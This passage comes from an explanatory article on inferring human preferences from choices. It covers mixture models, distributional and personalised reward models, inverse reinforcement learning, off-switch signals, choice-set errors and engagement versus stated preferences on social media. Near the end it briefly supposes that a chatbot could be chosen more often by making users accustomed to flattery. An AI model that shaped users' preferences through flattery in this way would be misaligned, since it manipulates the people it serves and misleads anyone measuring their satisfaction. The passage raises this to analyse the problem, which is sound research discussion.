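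With four options, choices no longer determine how common each ranking is. Choices from every set of two, three and four options give 17 independent numbers, but specifying the shares of the 24 possible rankings takes 23. A mixture model makes up for the missing information by assuming that a few groups explain the data.

The required set size depends on the number of groups. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, proved that choices from sets of up to three can't always identify a mixture of two groups. Choices from sets of up to four always can, if there are at least four options in total. For three groups, sets of up to five aren't always enough.

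*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) shows that sets of two and three identify two groups except in special cases, which a mixture drawn at random would almost certainly avoid. But a mixture close to one of those cases could still take a lot of data to estimate. In *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020), the algorithm for groups of unequal size needs a number of choices that grows with the cube of the number of options, and the sets have to grow as well.

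These results assume that the same options appear in many different sets, which suits a restaurant menu much better than chatbot answers.

### What the extra option buys in practice

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also proved that picks from sets of three are enough to learn the probit model's correlations. They then tested whether this helps predict individual tastes. They gave a model one person's ranking of four items and had it predict which of two other items that person preferred. In one simulation, where options tended to be liked or disliked together, the model trained on picks from three was right 79 percent of the time, while the one trained on pairs did no better than chance.

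The gains nearly disappeared on real data. On one set of sushi rankings, the model trained on picks from three was right 68 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the plain Luce model. On jokes and films, the two models were within a percentage point of each other. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute this to some items being much more popular than others, which the Luce model already captures. The probit model trained on pairs did worse than the Luce model, so modelling disagreement from pairs can be less accurate than ignoring it.

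The correlations were more useful for choosing several options at once. The Luce model's best two-item sushi menu was two kinds of tuna. The menu from the model trained on choices from sets of three was tuna and sea urchin, which is divisive but appeals to people who don't like tuna. More people found their favourite on the second menu.

### A range of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing who made each choice. Their preference model gives each answer a distribution of scores, for instance a normal distribution with its own mean and spread. A wide spread suggests that hidden context affects how people judge the answer.

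They tested this on a dataset in which some labelers chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, with nothing in the data to mark which was which. They also measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The cautious versions score each answer near the bottom of its range.

| Preference model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
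|---|---|---|
| One score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Flexible distribution, mean score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Flexible distribution, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributions helped only when the researchers used the cautious score. That score suits safety, where an answer that one group considers harmful is worth avoiding. In the college example, it could make matters worse by penalising the grant information for being divisive.

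The method also assumes that the scores of two answers vary independently. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' result implies that we can't test this assumption with pairs, so the spreads are a useful warning sign but don't measure how much people disagree.

### A score for each person

Knowing which choices came from the same person makes the problem much easier. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that two comparisons per person can identify the distribution of preferences under mild conditions, while one per person can't. In the opening example, a developer could ask everyone to choose between A and B, then between B and C. Forty people would pick A and then B, 35 would pick B both times, and 25 would pick B and then C, which separates the three groups.

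Fitting a separate model to each person would take too many choices, so most methods share information between people. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses one called LoRe, which learns a few shared scoring functions and gives each person a set of weights:

score for person n = Σₖ wₙₖ × Vₖ(option)

Each person's weights on the scoring functions are nonnegative and add up to 1. Suppose one function scores A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, and another scores them at 0, 1.5 and 2. People who put all their weight on the first function rank the options A, B, C, and those who put it all on the second rank them C, B, A. A person who puts 40 percent on the first and 60 percent on the second gets scores of 0.8, 1.3 and 1.2, and ranks them B, C, A. Two functions therefore cover all three groups, and a new user only has to make enough choices for us to estimate one weight.

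Learning the functions themselves requires labelers who differ. If all the labelers shared the first group's taste, we could learn nothing about the second function from their choices, however many they made. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) examines how much diversity is needed. Community Alignment is better suited to learning the functions than a large dataset of anonymous picks, because it has many picks per person. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) attempts the harder task of inferring personal rewards without knowing who made each choice.

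Other methods differ mainly in how they represent a person. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), PAL borrows from political science the idea that each person has an ideal point in a shared space. VPL infers a hidden description of the user. The evidence for such methods is often indirect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) notes that VPL was tested on adapting a policy through questions in simulated control tasks, while its language experiments tested only the reward model. FSPO trains on synthetic data organised by user.

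When a system has to give everyone the same answer, its developer must decide how to combine people's personal scores. Averaging them would give careful readers more influence than careless ones who care just as much about the answer, because score gaps reflect how consistently a person chooses. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that methods that allow for different tastes generally assume everyone expresses them with equal strength. Rescaling each person's scores to the same range before averaging would give a person who barely cares as much influence as one whose college place depends on the answer.

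## Reading human values from choices

In nearly all the examples so far, people chose from options they were given. But people also show what they want when they steer a robot around a rug, push its arm away or switch it off. Researchers can treat this behaviour as a one-of-many choice too, because the person could have done something else. The Luce rule then applies to far more than menus and chatbot answers, but researchers have to guess what the alternatives were.

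### A demonstration as a pick from every possible route

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people are trying to achieve by watching them do it. Suppose a person steers a robot across a room. Each step has a score, which researchers in this field call a reward, and R is the total reward of a route. The maximum-entropy version of the method assumes that the person takes route τ with probability

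P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Σ exp(R(τ′))

where the sum runs over every possible route τ′ from the same starting point, including τ itself. Zhu and colleagues point out that this is the same model of choice as in learning from comparisons. Fitting it means minimising the softmax loss, with the demonstrated route as the winner and all the other routes as losers. The difference is that nobody showed the person the losers or asked for a comparison.

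There are far too many rejected routes to list. A robot that can move in four directions has over a million ten-step routes and about a trillion twenty-step ones. In the method that Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, the gradient is the difference between how often the person visited each part of the room and how often the model predicts they would, and a program can calculate the predicted visits without going through the routes one by one. Training then raises the reward of places that the person visited more often than predicted.

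Zhu and colleagues derived the first bound on the method's error for a given number of demonstrations. The bound gets worse as the number of possible routes grows, but they suggest that splitting each demonstration into pairs might improve the bound. A related method treats each step as a separate choice among the available actions and scores an action by the best total reward that could follow it.

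### Corrections, instructions and the off switch

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the idea to many other kinds of behaviour. Their method needs the set of options the person implicitly chose from, and a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour, since only that has a reward. The Luce rule then gives the probability of the person's choice. It multiplies each reward by β (one divided by the temperature), which measures how reliably people pick the better option.

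| What the person does | What they could have done | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a route | Taken any other route | The route itself |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Pushed it any other way | The robot's planned motion, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Nothing | The motion so far, followed by standing still |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Given any other instruction | Any route that fits the instruction |
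| Punishes the robot | Rewarded it | The behaviour the person had expected |

Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug. Crossing has a reward of −2 if the owner minds and 1 if not. Standing still has a reward of 0 either way. With β = 1, an owner who minds presses the off switch 88 percent of the time, and one who doesn't mind presses it 27 percent of the time. If both were equally likely beforehand, pressing the switch raises the probability that the owner minds from 50 to 77 percent.

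Rejected alternatives also help to interpret language. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. Even the type of feedback can be informative, because an owner who uses the off switch has decided not to correct the robot or talk to it.

Developers can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, provided that each piece is independent once the reward is known. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative feedback while the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine adjustments. The researchers warn that relying on an implied choice set is risky because nobody observes it and the developer may get it wrong.

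### How wrong alternatives reverse a preference

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because they noticed only its flashy wrapping. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger pack will infer that the shopper prefers flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

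A numerical example shows how strong the false conclusion can be. Suppose a shopper notices two identical packs of peanuts, priced at $4 and $6, and buys the $4 one. The shopper never sees the $1 and $2 packs on a low shelf. The robot initially gives equal probability to two hypotheses: each extra dollar lowers a pack's score by 1, or raises it by 1. The table shows what the robot infers from the purchase under the Luce rule.

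| Packs the robot assumes the shopper considered | Probability that the shopper likes high prices |
|---|---|
| $4 and $6 (correct) | 12% |
| $1, $2 and $4 | 96% |
| $1, $2, $4 and $6 | 77% |

In the second row, the shopper appears to have picked the most expensive pack, so the robot becomes almost certain of the opposite of the truth. Adding the $6 pack makes the robot less certain, because the shopper has now turned down a worse option.

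Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulated grids where a robot had to reach a goal and avoid lava. They measured regret, which is how much worse the robot did than it would have done with the correct choice set. In some tests, the robot wrongly assumed that the simulated person had considered the best option. Average regret was then 0.23 if the robot's choice set included every option the person had considered, and 2.06 if it left some out. Median regret was zero in both cases, so the higher average came from a few large failures, the worst with a regret of 24.7.

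Some errors did no harm on average. If the person would make the same choice from either set, assuming too few alternatives hurts about as often as assuming too many helps. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a large set. A large set only limits the damage in the peanut example, where the robot still gets the answer wrong. A search log that counts every result on the page as rejected has the same fault.

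An error in the assumed set of options is easy to catch when a person does something outside that set. The developer then knows the set is wrong and can have the robot fall back on a safe default.

### Why behaviour can't separate values from mistakes

Even when we know the true choice set, we can't infer people's values from their picks alone. Suppose people pick answers A, B, C and D 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the time. The usual explanation is that A has the highest score and people tend to pick high-scoring answers, but the percentages could be the same if D had the highest score and people tended to pick low-scoring ones. Reversing both the scores and the way people choose leaves every prediction unchanged, in every choice set.

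Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what a person wants. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. This holds even if the researcher knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data doesn't help. Without assumptions about the planner, no strategy for serving the person can guarantee a loss smaller than half the largest possible one.

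Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By that measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and does it perfectly.
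- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do at each moment, and fails every time.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The researchers argue that a realistic explanation needs a longer program, but they don't prove it. They do show that reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we can't use simplicity even to distinguish what people want from the opposite.

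### Assumptions that make the inference possible

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that learning values is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when others have made a mistake, and they often agree. They must therefore share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as a sensible choice or a plausible goal.

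Even the weak assumption that people pick better options more often than worse ones rules out the reversed scores for A, B, C and D. But it doesn't identify systematic mistakes. The OpenAI labelers who kept picking copied summaries may have liked them or may have wanted to save time, and their picks would look the same either way.

Developers can build known biases, such as short-sighted planning, into the model, but they may miss an important one. Alternatively, they can start with a model of a person who makes only random errors, then adjust it to fit the behaviour.

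Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, prefer to assume that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Under this assumption, many apparent biases are sensible shortcuts, and a choice made after long thought is better evidence of a person's values than a quick one. They say this may avoid the problem of reversed values. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea, which explains biases as the best use of limited thinking in the environment where humans evolved. They thought it would be extremely hard to apply, and objected that it treats what evolution favoured as what people value. The second objection has less force against Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who need only assume that thinking takes time and effort.

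One can also ask people what they want. An answer is behaviour too, so using it requires assuming that people usually answer sincerely and know what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change what people say about their values. Still, people can say that they regret clicking on a video, which the click alone doesn't show.

### When people keep choosing what they don't want

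Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how a platform can make its users worse off while sincerely trying to please them. In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. An item, such as a video, is worth v on average to the reflective side while it remains interested, and the time it takes could have been spent on something worth W. After each item, the reflective side stays interested with probability q. Once it has lost interest, the impulsive side still makes the user watch another item with probability p, which adds nothing and costs W. On average:

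items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away altogether. The table uses v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More compulsive | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Still more compulsive | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
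| Slightly more again | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same session length, but users benefit twice as much in the second. A platform that measures only session length can't tell the two apart. If it keeps making its content more compulsive, sessions get longer until users suddenly quit.

Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest was hoping the host would take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine. Compulsive content may also be more valuable to the reflective side, in which case users can benefit from more of it, up to a point. The model also rests on the normative assumption that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones, which session lengths alone could never confirm.

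### What Twitter users did and what they said they wanted

The model shows only that engagement and benefit can diverge. To test whether they do on a real platform, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. Twitter ranked posts by predicting whether a user would reply, repost, linger or engage in other ways. The researchers collected the top ten tweets from each user's ranked timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

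The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility expressed by the author towards an opposing political group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
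| Reader wants such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline, so judging by behaviour, they preferred it. But going by their answers, the ranking was only slightly better than showing the latest tweets, and it was worse for political tweets. These differences are modest, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

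Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each user's roughly 20 tweets by whether the user had said they wanted them. The new timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. It was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side, while hostility towards that side stayed about the same. People's considered preferences can therefore be one-sided too. Because there were so few tweets to choose from, the results can't show what a platform could achieve by ranking everything this way.

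A newer study suggests that some kinds of behaviour reflect people's values better than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their values in autumn 2024 and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Users' values correlated on average at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the ranking algorithm promoted.

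Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies barely matched them, at 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats, perhaps because people often reply to posts they object to. According to the study, X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This weighting could explain why the algorithm promotes values its users don't share, but the study doesn't establish the cause. The data on individual engagement came from 149 people, and only 6.8 percent of the recorded events were replies.

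These results are a stronger warning about logs than about choices made for a training dataset. Reading four answers and picking the best is more like answering the survey than like scrolling through a feed. But labelers can still be in a hurry, and may at first like an answer that they would reject after checking it.

### Should AI systems aim to satisfy preferences at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even accurate preferences would be the wrong target, because a preference ranks one option above another without giving the reason. Two people may pick the same chatbot answer, one because it is honest and the other because it is kind. A model trained on that choice has no information about how either person would choose when honesty and kindness conflict. The researchers think that people construct preferences from reasons and values as they decide, so a model that has learned only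 the preferences may generalise in ways those people wouldn't endorse.

Some values may also have no common scale. The paper's example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure country without political freedom. A person may be unable to rank these options and still not consider them equally good. The Luce rule can't represent this, because it gives every option a score and treats an even split between two options as a sign that their scores are equal.

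The researchers suggest modelling decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards such as honesty and helpfulness, then weighs these judgments against each other where possible, and finally decides. The researchers doubt that the standards can be recovered from decisions alone, and suggest also using what language models have learned from human writing about words like "honest".

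They propose aligning an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant. The people the system affects would negotiate and agree on these standards. The system could then refuse to help one user harm another, however strongly the first user preferred it.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly through their dealings with AI systems. A system can satisfy more preferences by giving people what they want or by changing what they want, and measuring satisfaction alone doesn't show which happened. For example, a chatbot that gets its users accustomed to flattery might be chosen more often each month without becoming more useful.

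These are good reasons not to treat a preference model's score as a definition of what is valuable, but weaker reasons to stop collecting choices, because the alternatives also have problems. People find it hard to write down everything they want from a system. Surveys are imperfect too. According to the 2025 journal version of the Twitter study, economists often trust behaviour more, since what people say may not predict what they do. The study adds that platforms can use both surveys and behaviour. At a workshop, 18 experts from seven major content platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make users more likely to keep coming back.

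Even with agreed standards, somebody has to judge whether a particular answer meets them. A one-of-many choice can help with that if the question is specific. A labeler asked "Which of these answers is the most accurate?" has to apply a standard, while one asked "Which do you prefer?" can choose for any reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise current practice for treating these two kinds of judgment as the same. Developers can avoid that by recording the question with each choice, fitting a separate score for each standard, and giving labelers time to check the answers before they pick.
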